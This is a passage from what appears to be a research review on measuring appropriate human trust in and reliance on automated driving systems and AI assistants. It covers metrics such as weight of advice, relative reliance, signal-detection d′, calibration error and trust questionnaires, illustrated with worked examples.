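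Failures reduced trust in this experiment mainly when drivers had not expected them. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019) similarly found in *The More You Know* that a malfunction in highly automated driving lowered trust temporarily, but telling drivers about it beforehand prevented the drop. Developers may therefore lose more trust by concealing faults than by disclosing them.

The correct description seems to have worked in Beggiato's simulator, but the class on the Swedish test track did not prevent crashes. One likely reason is that people forget limits they don't encounter. In the simulator, drivers who were warned about problems that never occurred gradually dropped them from their understanding of the cruise control, and were less alert to them by the second drive. The same happened on real roads, where 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times. On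 the test track, drivers took the class up to two weeks before the drive, then drove for half an hour with almost no reason to remember it.

Experiencing one of a system's limits may not prepare people for another. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted out of its lane halfway through the drive, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 drivers still hit the garbage bag.

Repeated practice with announced limits looks more promising. In two simulator studies in Munich in 2024, 45 people drove the same city commute five times with partial automation. For 22 people, the car handled everything, while the other 23 were prompted to take over five times per drive, with four seconds' notice. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier. It gave no warning, and the display still showed the system as active.

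| | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered announced limits also trusted the car less and reacted sooner. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, so watching the road more doesn't explain the faster reactions. The drivers who had encountered limits did look at the instrument panel more, perhaps because the takeover messages appeared there. They might have been waiting for a message, but they still responded faster to a failure that came without one.

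The two groups were small and took part months apart instead of being randomly assigned. The car monitored everyone's gaze and warned drivers who looked away too long, which probably limited any difference between the groups in time spent watching the road. This monitoring met current regulatory requirements but did not prevent the collisions.

### Showing uncertainty during the drive

Unlike an introduction, which describes what might go wrong, a display can show when trouble is likely. Helldin and colleagues tested this in 2013 by continuously showing some drivers how uncertain it was that the car could drive itself. These drivers took over faster when needed than drivers without the display, but they also spent more time looking away from the road.

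Together, the gaze and takeover-time results suggest that drivers used the display to decide when to pay attention. This is what a designer aiming for selective reliance would want, although it depends on uncertainty rising before the car fails. Measuring only gaze would have suggested that the display made drivers complacent, while measuring only takeover time would have suggested that it made them more careful.

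Another simulator experiment used a simple symbol to mark the automation's uncertainty. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also knew more about how the automation could fail and gave it higher trust ratings, so safer use did not require lower trust in this experiment.

*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) tested a display of what the car perceives around it. In city driving, the display made drivers switch off the automation less often and did not slow their response when they had to take over. It reduced under-reliance if the car could have handled the situations in which drivers would otherwise have switched off. Counting how often they switched off cannot show this, because they may sometimes have been right to do so.

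All these displays can help with a failure that the car detects or anticipates, but not with an obstacle that its sensors miss entirely. A driver who has learned to look up only when the display changes could then be worse off than a driver with no display. The problem is probably more serious for language models, whose confidence only imperfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, as Yona and colleagues describe.

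### From driving to conversation

Each driving measure has a rough equivalent in conversations with an AI assistant. To test discrimination, an experimenter has to record how people respond to both right and wrong answers.

| In a car | In a conversation | Evidence of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road | Opening a source | People check wrong answers more often than right ones |
| Taking over | Overriding the advice or leaving the assistant | People do this mostly when the advice is wrong |
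| An unannounced failure | A fluent false answer | People catch it without any hint from the assistant |
| The initial description | Onboarding text or a disclaimer | People become more careful where the assistant is weak, and not elsewhere |
| An uncertainty display | Confidence shown with an answer | People check more when confidence is low, and errors are more common there |

Video from the test track showed drivers looking at the garbage bag before they hit it. Checking an assistant's sources is likewise not proof of good judgement. A person can open the source for a medical claim, skim it expecting it to agree with the assistant, and miss the sentence that contradicts it. A measure based on clicks would still count this person as careful.

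The findings on introductions suggest that a general disclaimer will have little lasting effect. "This assistant can make mistakes" gives people no idea where to be careful, so at best they become slightly more doubtful about everything. Naming the kinds of question on which the assistant is weak should help more, but drivers also forgot specific limits when they didn't encounter them. Chatbot users may encounter a limit many times without noticing, so it seems to them that the problem they were warned about never happens.

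Driver assistance and chatbot advice differ most in how soon the user discovers an error. A driver who wrongly leaves an obstacle to the car finds out within seconds. Someone who takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's mistaken advice may develop a bleeding ulcer weeks later and never connect it with the conversation, and someone who gets a wrong date for a historical event may repeat it for life. Beggiato's drivers corrected an idealised description of the cruise control because they saw it fail. Someone seeking advice often gets no such correction. Takeover time also has no clear equivalent, since nothing in the conversation marks the moment when the error becomes visible.

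Taking over is also easier in a car than in a conversation. Most drivers can steer around a garbage bag once they realise they need to, whereas a person who rejects medical advice still needs an answer. An unnecessary takeover is usually only a minor inconvenience to the driver, so driving researchers can reasonably concentrate on takeovers that come too late. A person who rejects correct medical advice, however, may go without a treatment that would have helped. Researchers who borrow the staged failure from driving studies to test chatbots therefore also need to include many cases in which the assistant is right, and count how often people reject those answers.

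## Measuring reliance from answers before and after advice

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing it. In the judge-advisor procedure, the participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer to the same question. Psychologists first used this procedure to study how people take advice from one another.

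Most studies of appropriate reliance now ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them did this. The measures calculated from these answers varied much more. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their answer after seeing the advice. Rates of agreement and switching can be the same whether people follow right or wrong advice, so they can't show whether reliance is appropriate.

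Transcripts of ordinary chats can't supply these measures either, because they seldom include the user's own answer. Biswas and Lin had to count users as accepting a reply whenever they carried on without questioning or disputing it.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

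weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 units towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) traces the measure to Harvey and Fischer in 1997. In typical tasks, people estimate the calories in a food or the distance between two cities.

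People usually give advice less than half the weight in their final answer. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found that they moved their answers 37% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description gave no hint of its quality. They moved 32% when the description suggested a poor advisor and 48% when it suggested a good one. People therefore respond to what they hear about an advisor, but this doesn't show that they can tell an advisor's good answers from its bad ones.

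If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average their estimates, giving the advice a weight of 50%. *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (2019) reports a weight of 33%, two-thirds of the best weight for individuals. But a higher weight is not always better. In the example, moving from 40 to 55 halves the error if the true value is 70 but doubles it if the true value is 45. A study of calibration therefore has to compare the weights people give to helpful and harmful advice.

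Whether advice improves an estimate depends on the person's first guess. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer logic questions and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars, before and after advice from GPT-4o. One jar held 856 jellybeans. Advice of 500 would be badly wrong, but it would help someone whose first guess was 300. For estimates, Bo and colleagues therefore counted it as correct to follow advice that was more accurate than the person's own guess.

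Their results also show how an average weight can mislead. Participants tended either to adopt the advice or to ignore it, with fewer in between, so an average of 0.5 could describe almost nobody. The rate of reliance also depended heavily on how much movement towards the advice counted as reliance. It was 79.7% of cases if any movement counted, 60.7% if participants had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

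The formula can also give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. One participant guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and changed the guess to 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues left such values out of the analysis.

### Switching and holding firm

For questions with a right answer, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that use only the cases where the advice contradicts the person's first answer. Relative AI reliance concerns people who start out wrong and receive right advice:

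relative AI reliance = switches to the right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance concerns people who start out right and receive wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right in 60 cases, and the person switches to the advice in 42 of them. Relative AI reliance is 42/60, or 0.70, and the other 18 cases are under-reliance. In another 30 cases, the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and the person keeps the first answer in 12 of them. Relative self-reliance is 12/30, or 0.40, and the other 18 cases are over-reliance.

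Either measure is easy to maximise alone. A person who always switches to the AI's advice scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches scores the reverse. If a person switches at random, the two scores add up to about 1, whatever the rate of switching. Random switching in 65% of disagreements, for instance, gives scores of about 0.65 and 0.35. The person in the example switches to right advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 60% of the time, which gives scores of 0.70 and 0.40. Their total of 1.10 is only slightly better than chance.

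The same check changes the interpretation of one of Schemmer's own results. In that experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system that was right on half of the reviews shown. Those who saw only the advice had a relative self-reliance of 71.9% and a relative AI reliance of 29.6%. This means they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these people mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

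Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, and their relative self-reliance was slightly lower, at 69.5%. The gap between how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice therefore grew from about 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. This suggests that the second group was better at telling right advice from wrong, but each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

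In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. People may have just become more willing to accept advice, but researchers who reported only one of these measures would have called the explanations a success or a failure, depending on which they chose.

### Discrimination and acceptance bias

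Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, can separate these two changes. In this model, each piece of advice gives a person some impression of how sound it is. Right advice makes a better impression on average, but some wrong advice makes a better impression than some right advice. The person accepts any advice that makes a better impression than some cutoff. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, and acceptance bias depends on where the person sets the cutoff.

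Researchers can't see the impressions, but they can estimate both quantities from H, the share of right advice that a person accepts, and F, the share of wrong advice that the person accepts:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.04 for 85% and about −0.25 for 40%. A d′ of 0 means a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher d′ means they are better at telling the two apart. A negative c means the person tends to accept advice in general, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

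Suppose an assistant advises a person on 200 questions, and its advice is right for 140 and wrong for 60. Each question has two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer. The assistant's designers then try two changes: a general warning that it makes mistakes, and a feature that helps people spot its errors.

| | Right advice accepted (of 140) | Wrong advice accepted (of 60) | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
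|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 119 | 36 | 0.78 | −0.64 | 143 |
| With a general warning | 98 | 24 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 134 |
| With help in spotting errors | 119 | 24 | 1.29 | −0.39 | 155 |

The warning and the help in spotting errors both cut over-reliance by a third, from 36 cases to 24. The warning only moves the person's cutoff for accepting advice, so they also reject 21 more pieces of right advice. Their discrimination stays the same, and they make nine fewer correct decisions. Help in spotting errors leaves the acceptance of right advice unchanged and adds 12 correct decisions. A fall in over-reliance is therefore not evidence of better calibration unless researchers also know how often people accepted right advice before and after the change.

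With d′ fixed at 0.78, changing acceptance bias can improve decisions very little. The best possible cutoff gives about 145 correct decisions, two more than with the original assistant. Accepting all the advice would give 140, more than after the warning.

Simpler summaries of H and F can make a shift in acceptance look like better discrimination. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following harmful advice (H/F), so that 1 represents chance. In the example, H/F rises from 1.42 with the original assistant to 1.75 with the warning, although d′ does not change. Looking at both rates is therefore safer. Bo and colleagues found that their interventions mostly reduced reliance on good and bad advice alike. The exception was a disclaimer that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on the logic questions, which a shift in acceptance bias alone cannot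 do. The disclaimer did not produce the same improvement in the estimation task.

A single score for appropriate reliance has a similar weakness. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against treating the higher score as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

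The d′ formula assumes that people's impressions of right advice vary as much as their impressions of wrong advice. If they don't, moving the cutoff for accepting advice can change d′ slightly. A small difference in d′ between groups with very different acceptance rates is therefore weak evidence that one group is better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Agreement, anchoring and second thoughts

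As in the clinical experiments, some answers that match wrong advice are mistakes the person would have made anyway. Suppose the 60 and 30 disagreements in the earlier example come from a set of 200 questions, and the person and the AI make the same mistake on another 30. If the person keeps those 30 answers, 48 final answers match wrong advice, but the advice caused only 18 of them.

Agreement can also inflate d′. Someone who never reads the advice and answers 80% of two-option questions correctly will match right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 1.68, higher than any in the table. To account for this, researchers can calculate H and F only from disagreements, or give the same questions to randomly assigned groups and compare d′ between them, since unaided skill should then be about equal.

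*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreements between people and AI in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, people kept their answer in 80%. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people distinguished correct from incorrect advice a little but mostly rejected both.

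The procedure may cause some of this resistance. People may become anchored to their first answer and give the advice less consideration. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. They cite earlier evidence that working alone first may reduce over-reliance, so asking for a first answer can change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

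Berger's data are consistent with anchoring. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer chose the same answer as the AI 71% of the time. People who had started out wrong switched to that answer about half as often when the AI gave it as advice. The comparison is imperfect because people who get a question wrong may be less able than others to recognise the right answer.

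Showing the advice together with the question avoids anchoring, but researchers then can't tell what the person would have answered alone. Bo and colleagues also argue that this design gives participants less reason to engage with the question and can produce artificially high over-reliance. The better choice depends on the situation being studied. A student who checks finished homework with a chatbot already has an answer, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar symptom often doesn't, and the judge-advisor procedure may underestimate how readily that person would accept wrong advice. Researchers can get an unaided comparison without anchoring by having one group answer alone and another see the advice immediately, although this shows only how the groups differ, not which individuals the advice influenced.

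People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to advice. They reconsider, lose concentration or click the wrong button. On a two-option question, anyone who changes an answer that conflicts with the advice ends up agreeing with it, even if the advice didn't influence them. If people would change 5% of their answers when asked twice without advice, about 5 points of their switching rate may be unrelated to the advice. A control group that answers twice without advice can measure how often people switch on their own.

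With more than two options, rejecting wrong advice no longer guarantees a right answer, and researchers have to decide how to treat cases where the person and the AI give different wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out of relative self-reliance. Bo and colleagues count keeping a wrong answer instead of switching to another wrong one as correct self-reliance. Their logic questions had five options, and people's first answers were right only 36% of the time, so such cases were common. Scores for "relative self-reliance" from the two experiments are therefore not comparable.

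### When errors are rare

Good assistants make few errors, which makes over-reliance hard to measure. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and each participant answers 20 questions. The average participant sees one wrong answer and either accepts it or doesn't, so F is 100% or 0%. At both values z is infinite, so d′ is undefined.

A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it when measuring how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. With only one wrong answer, the corrected F is 75% if the person accepts it and 25% if they don't. The correction makes it possible to calculate d′, but that one decision still changes d′ by about 1.35, more than twice the difference in d′ between the warning and the help in spotting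 errors in the earlier example.

Even after pooling participants, researchers need about 96 decisions about wrong advice to estimate an acceptance rate near 50% to within 10 points either way. If 5% of answers are wrong, that takes about 1,900 questions in each group, and more if some people are much more trusting than others. This is the main reason experimenters plant so many errors. In Bo's experiment, as in Schemmer's, half of the advice on questions with a right answer was wrong. Researchers can then estimate H and F efficiently, but the accuracy of people's final answers is a poor guide to how they would do with a better assistant.

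Rare errors also make it hard to do better than accepting everything. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for doing so, assuming that people keep their answers whenever the AI agrees with them:

relative self-reliance × IA > (1 − relative AI reliance) × CA

IA is the number of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice, and CA is the number with a wrong first answer and correct advice. The left side is the number of AI errors a person avoids, and the right side is the number of times the person rejects correct advice. For the person with scores of 0.70 and 0.40, the left side is 12 and the right side is 18. This person gets 54 of the 90 disagreements correct, but would get 30 by ignoring all advice and 60 by accepting all of it.

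The condition becomes much stricter as the assistant improves. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time without help, the assistant is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 two-option questions, the assistant will correctly contradict the person 285 times and wrongly contradict them 35 times. To do better than accepting all the advice, a person who catches all 35 errors still has to accept about 88% of the correct contradictions, and a person who catches half of the errors has to accept about 94%.

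When an assistant is right 95% of the time, even a useful ability to tell good advice from bad adds little. A person with a d′ of 1.29 and the best possible cutoff would make only about one more correct decision per 1,000 than someone who accepted everything. In the 200-question example, where 30% of the advice was wrong, the same d′ gave 15 more correct decisions.

People in Berger's datasets would also have done better by accepting more of the AI's advice. The AI was right 77% of the time on average. In every 1,000 cases, it contradicted people correctly about 210 times and wrongly about 130 times. At the average rates of switching and holding firm, people would get about 175 of those 340 disagreements right, compared with 210 if they always deferred to the AI. The clearest case was detecting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%.

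### Weighing errors and checks by their cost

These counts weight all mistakes equally. In the 200-question example, the general warning prevents 12 cases of over-reliance and causes 21 cases of under-reliance. If following wrong advice does more than 1.75 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the warning is worth having, even though discrimination has not improved. That could be true of the ibuprofen question, where a bleeding ulcer is much worse than a sore back. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) states the general principle that the best cutoff depends on discrimination, how common the signal is, and the relative harms and benefits of each outcome.

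Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use payoffs to separate two reasons people do badly with advice. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person takes the AI's answer, and compare it with the share in which a rational decision-maker with the same information would do so. They call the loss from taking too many or too few AI answers reliance loss, and the loss from taking the wrong ones discrimination loss.

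The person in the earlier example took the AI's answer in 60 of 90 disagreements, and the AI was right in 60 of the 90. If the questions contained enough information to identify every AI error, this person relied on the AI as often as a perfect decision-maker would, and the whole loss came from poor discrimination between right and wrong advice. If the questions contained no such information, the best policy would have been to accept all the advice, and the person relied on the AI too little. Yet this person followed 60% of the wrong advice, which most studies would call severe over-reliance. Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definitions lead to this kind of contradiction.

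Checking an answer takes time, so it too is worthwhile only if the expected benefit outweighs the time spent. Suppose participants earn 10 cents for each right answer and can pay 1 cent to see a source that always reveals and corrects an error. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth half a cent on average, so a sensible participant doesn't buy it. If the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worth 2 cents, which is more than its price. A participant who never checks the more accurate assistant is therefore making the best decision available, even though they will follow all of its errors. The junior doctor imagined by Holm and colleagues was in a similar position.

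Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, measure departures from this standard as regret:

g = Q\*(h, a) − V\*(h)

h is everything known so far, and a is the action taken, such as accepting, checking or replacing a partner's work. Q\*(h, a) is the expected total loss from taking that action and making the best choices afterwards. V\*(h) is the lowest expected total loss. The best action has a regret of 0, and both unnecessary checks and unwise acceptance count as errors.

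In one scenario, an archive team can test a source for a fee of 0.30. The result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, so buying the test has a regret of about 0.25. Seven language models faced this choice, and six bought the test. In 17 other scenarios, no available test could reduce later losses, even if it were free, yet one of the models paid for a test in 15 of them. An experimenter who rewarded all checking would have scored those purchases as good caution. These results come only from language models, so they are not evidence about people.

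Applying the formula to people requires a task with known probabilities and costs. The models received a description of how their partners performed and what each action cost, but people asking a chatbot for advice rarely have this information. Laboratory studies can supply it through payments and fees, but participants may treat a loss of 10 cents very differently from a risk to their health.

The most useful measure depends on what researchers want to know.

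| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How far does advice move people's estimates? | Weight of advice, calculated separately for helpful and harmful advice |
| Do people give up wrong answers and keep right ones? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together |
| Did a design improve discrimination or only change acceptance? | d′ and c, compared between randomly assigned groups |
| Are people better off with the assistant? | Final accuracy, compared with working alone and with accepting everything |
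| Do people check when it is worthwhile? | Regret, in a task with known error rates and costs |

Studies of right-or-wrong questions can serve most of these purposes if researchers publish the underlying counts. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis show that researchers classify the same combination differently. For example, when all three are wrong, some call it over-reliance and others leave it out.

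### Advice with no single correct answer

Many questions that people ask assistants, such as how much risk to take with a pension, have no answer that is right for everyone. Researchers can still measure influence by randomly assigning people to different advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products. Participants then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios and could revise their choices. The aggressive portfolio put 30% into a particular very-high-risk fund, while the conservative one put in 5%.

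The measure, called pass-through, is the share of the difference between the two recommendations that appears in people's final choices. For a single fund, suppose that people advised to hold 30% end up with 18% on average, and people advised to hold 5% end up with 9%. The recommendations differ by 25 points and the choices by 9, so the pass-through is 0.36. To include all 11 products, Choi and colleagues place each portfolio p on the line between the conservative recommendation C and the aggressive recommendation A:

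position = (A − C) · (p − C) / ‖A − C‖²

On this scale, the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. After adjusting for where people started, the two groups' average final positions differed by 0.37. Because the recommendations were assigned at random, people who would have chosen an aggressive portfolio anyway should be equally common in both groups, so existing agreement with the advice does not inflate the result.

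Choi and colleagues also found that 81% of people changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance on average. The pass-through of 0.37 therefore reflects both people who ignored the advice and people who followed it partway.

Pass-through measures how much advice influences people, but not whether it should have. Some comparisons have a right answer even when the overall question doesn't. A portfolio with a higher expected return and lower risk than another is better for almost any investor. In the experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio beat the AI's in both respects, but this was true for only 3%. Researchers could use such cases to test whether people reject advice for good reasons.

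Another option is to grade decisions by their expected outcomes. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where doctors must decide how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give. The study placed the treatments on a grid and recorded whether participants chose a plan the AI had mentioned, one next to it or one further away. When a recommended treatment was poor, participants who chose a neighbouring plan made the best decision far more often than those who chose one further away. Counting only whether participants accepted the advice would have classed both groups as rejecting it.

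Researchers can also plant a factual error in advice that is otherwise a matter of judgement. For example, whether to rent or buy a home depends on what someone wants, but advice about it may cite a tax rule that can be checked. Researchers can give some people the correct rule and others a false one, and see how many change their decision because of the error.

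## Measuring trust from ratings, confidence and checking

A final answer shows whether a person followed the advice, but not what they thought of it or whether they checked it. To learn those things, researchers give people trust questionnaires, ask how confident they are in particular answers, and record what they check. Any of these measures can change without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

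### What trust questionnaires ask

The questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

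Körber's Trust in Automation scale is broader. Its 19 items, listed in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), concern how reliable, predictable and familiar the system is, what its developers intend, how readily the person trusts automation in general, and how far they trust this system. For a chatbot, the item "The developers are trustworthy" measures trust in a company, and someone may distrust the company but find its chatbot accurate. An average of all 19 items mixes these opinions. Researchers can also score each part separately, and according to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, they have concentrated on the parts about reliability and trust.

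### Reliability and validity

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent scores. The usual test is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to the different items go together. If k items vary about equally and have an average correlation of r with one another, then:

alpha = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

A 12-item scale with an average correlation of 0.55 between items has an alpha of about 0.94, which is the value McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found for the Jian scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They also made a three-item version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly without long interruptions. Its items are about being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. Its alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation above 0.9, so people treat the three items as almost the same question.

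A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. McGrath and colleagues had people read about an assistant that had helped them choose a phone plan. Average trust was 5.03 out of 7 when the plan had turned out well and 3.38 when it had turned out badly. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendations. But the assistant was imaginary, and people answered just after rating their trust in it. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend.

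Scores on the Jian scale also vary with a chatbot's accuracy, at least when its errors are obvious. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot or an automated car that either performed well or failed. The failing chatbot claimed, for example, that the sky is brown. Its average trust score was 2.00, compared with 4.57 for the chatbot that answered correctly. Tests with such obvious failures give little evidence of whether ratings follow accuracy when people can't judge the answers themselves.

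### Questionnaires for chatbots

Researchers usually adapt an older scale for chatbots by replacing "the system" with "the AI" or a similar term, and they often shorten it. For example, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) took three of Jian's 12 items, reworded them to refer to "the responder" and used a five-point scale. Scharowski and colleagues warn that such changes can alter what a scale measures, and that researchers rarely retest the scale afterwards.

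They also argue against combining trust and distrust into one score. The two had a correlation of −0.70 in their data, whereas Jian and colleagues had found a nearly perfect −0.95. A person may trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust the references it supplies, and both attitudes are well calibrated if the poems are good and the references are often false. A single average could give this person the same middling score as someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion.

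McGrath and colleagues also found that the trust and distrust items formed separate groups, but they still consider the overall score usable. Both teams note that the negative wording of the distrust items may partly explain the split. Reporting the two scores separately requires no extra questions, so it seems safer.

Another way to avoid a misleading average is to ask about particular tasks. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students rated their trust in ChatGPT separately for summarising, coding, proofreading and generating ideas. Separate ratings fit Lee and See's idea of functional specificity.

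Researchers have also written new trust scales for language models. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, developed a six-item index with data from 1,000 US respondents. One part measures emotional closeness to the models and the other measures "reliance", though still through ratings rather than behaviour. One item reads "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". Agreement counts as higher trust, even though a cautious user would also keep the last word. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people may have responded only to the first half of the item. The two-part structure is also uncertain, since *Talk2AI* (2026), which followed people through repeated conversations with models, settled on seven items that formed a single factor.

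Other new questionnaires extend trust beyond accuracy. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) includes trust in a chatbot to handle sensitive information safely. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) measures emotional trust, competence, good intentions and perceived risk. Its scores correlated with how often people used generative AI (0.44), but also with self-reported tendencies towards addiction to it (0.38). A high score on such a scale therefore doesn't show that someone's use is sensible.

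None of these scores can be compared directly with accuracy. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, researchers cannot tell whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high or too low. Ratings can show that one group trusts an assistant more than another group, but to identify overtrust, researchers need people to estimate how often the assistant is right.

### Confidence in individual answers

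Researchers can get such estimates by asking people, after each answer, how likely it is to be right. They can then use one calculation to measure calibration on average and another to measure it answer by answer.

Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, averaged over groups of answers. Researchers put answers with similar confidence into the same group, find the gap for each group and give larger groups more weight:

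calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The curve plots the share of right answers a person would accept against the share of wrong ones, as the confidence needed to accept an answer changes.

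Suppose a person rates 100 answers from an assistant, using only two levels of confidence, and 80 of the answers are right. The assistant's designers then try either a general warning or a feature that helps people spot errors.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 95% for 60 answers (54 right) | 75% for 40 answers (26 right) | 0.07 | 0.69 |
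| With a general warning | 85% for 60 answers (54 right) | 65% for 40 answers (26 right) | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| With help in spotting errors | 95% for 70 answers (66 right) | 75% for 30 answers (14 right) | 0.09 | 0.81 |

For the original assistant, accuracy is 90% in the first group and 65% in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Pairing each of the 80 right answers with each of the 20 wrong ones gives 1,600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 14 = 756 pairs, and they tie in 688. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (756 + 344) / 1,600, or 0.69.

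The warning lowers the person's confidence in every answer by 10 points. This more than halves the calibration error, but the person is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Help in spotting errors improves the AUC but increases the calibration error, because the person is still 75% confident in a group of answers that are now mostly wrong. In a study that reported only calibration error, the warning would look better.

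The calibration error in the last row still matters. A person who is 75% confident in those 30 answers may well follow them, although 16 are wrong. They doubt these answers more than the others, but not enough to act differently.

AUC measures the same ability as d′. If people's impressions of answers follow the signal detection model, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The d′ values of 0.78 and 1.29 in the earlier example correspond to AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.82. Confidence ratings also capture degrees of doubt that a choice to accept or reject leaves out. Like d′, AUC is unreliable when a participant sees only one or two wrong answers.

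Calibration error also needs many answers. If someone is 80% confident in each of ten answers, and each has an 80% chance of being right, their confidence and accuracy will differ by about 10 points on average through luck alone. The measure also doesn't show whether people are overconfident or underconfident. In the example, average confidence falls from 87% to 77% after the warning, which turns slight overconfidence into slight underconfidence, so researchers should also report average confidence minus accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* used both calibration error and AUC to compare people's confidence with the models' confidence.

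### Checking and challenging answers

People who doubt an answer may open a source, search the web, ask a follow-up question or dispute what the assistant told them. These actions show what they paid attention to, but not whether they drew the right conclusion.

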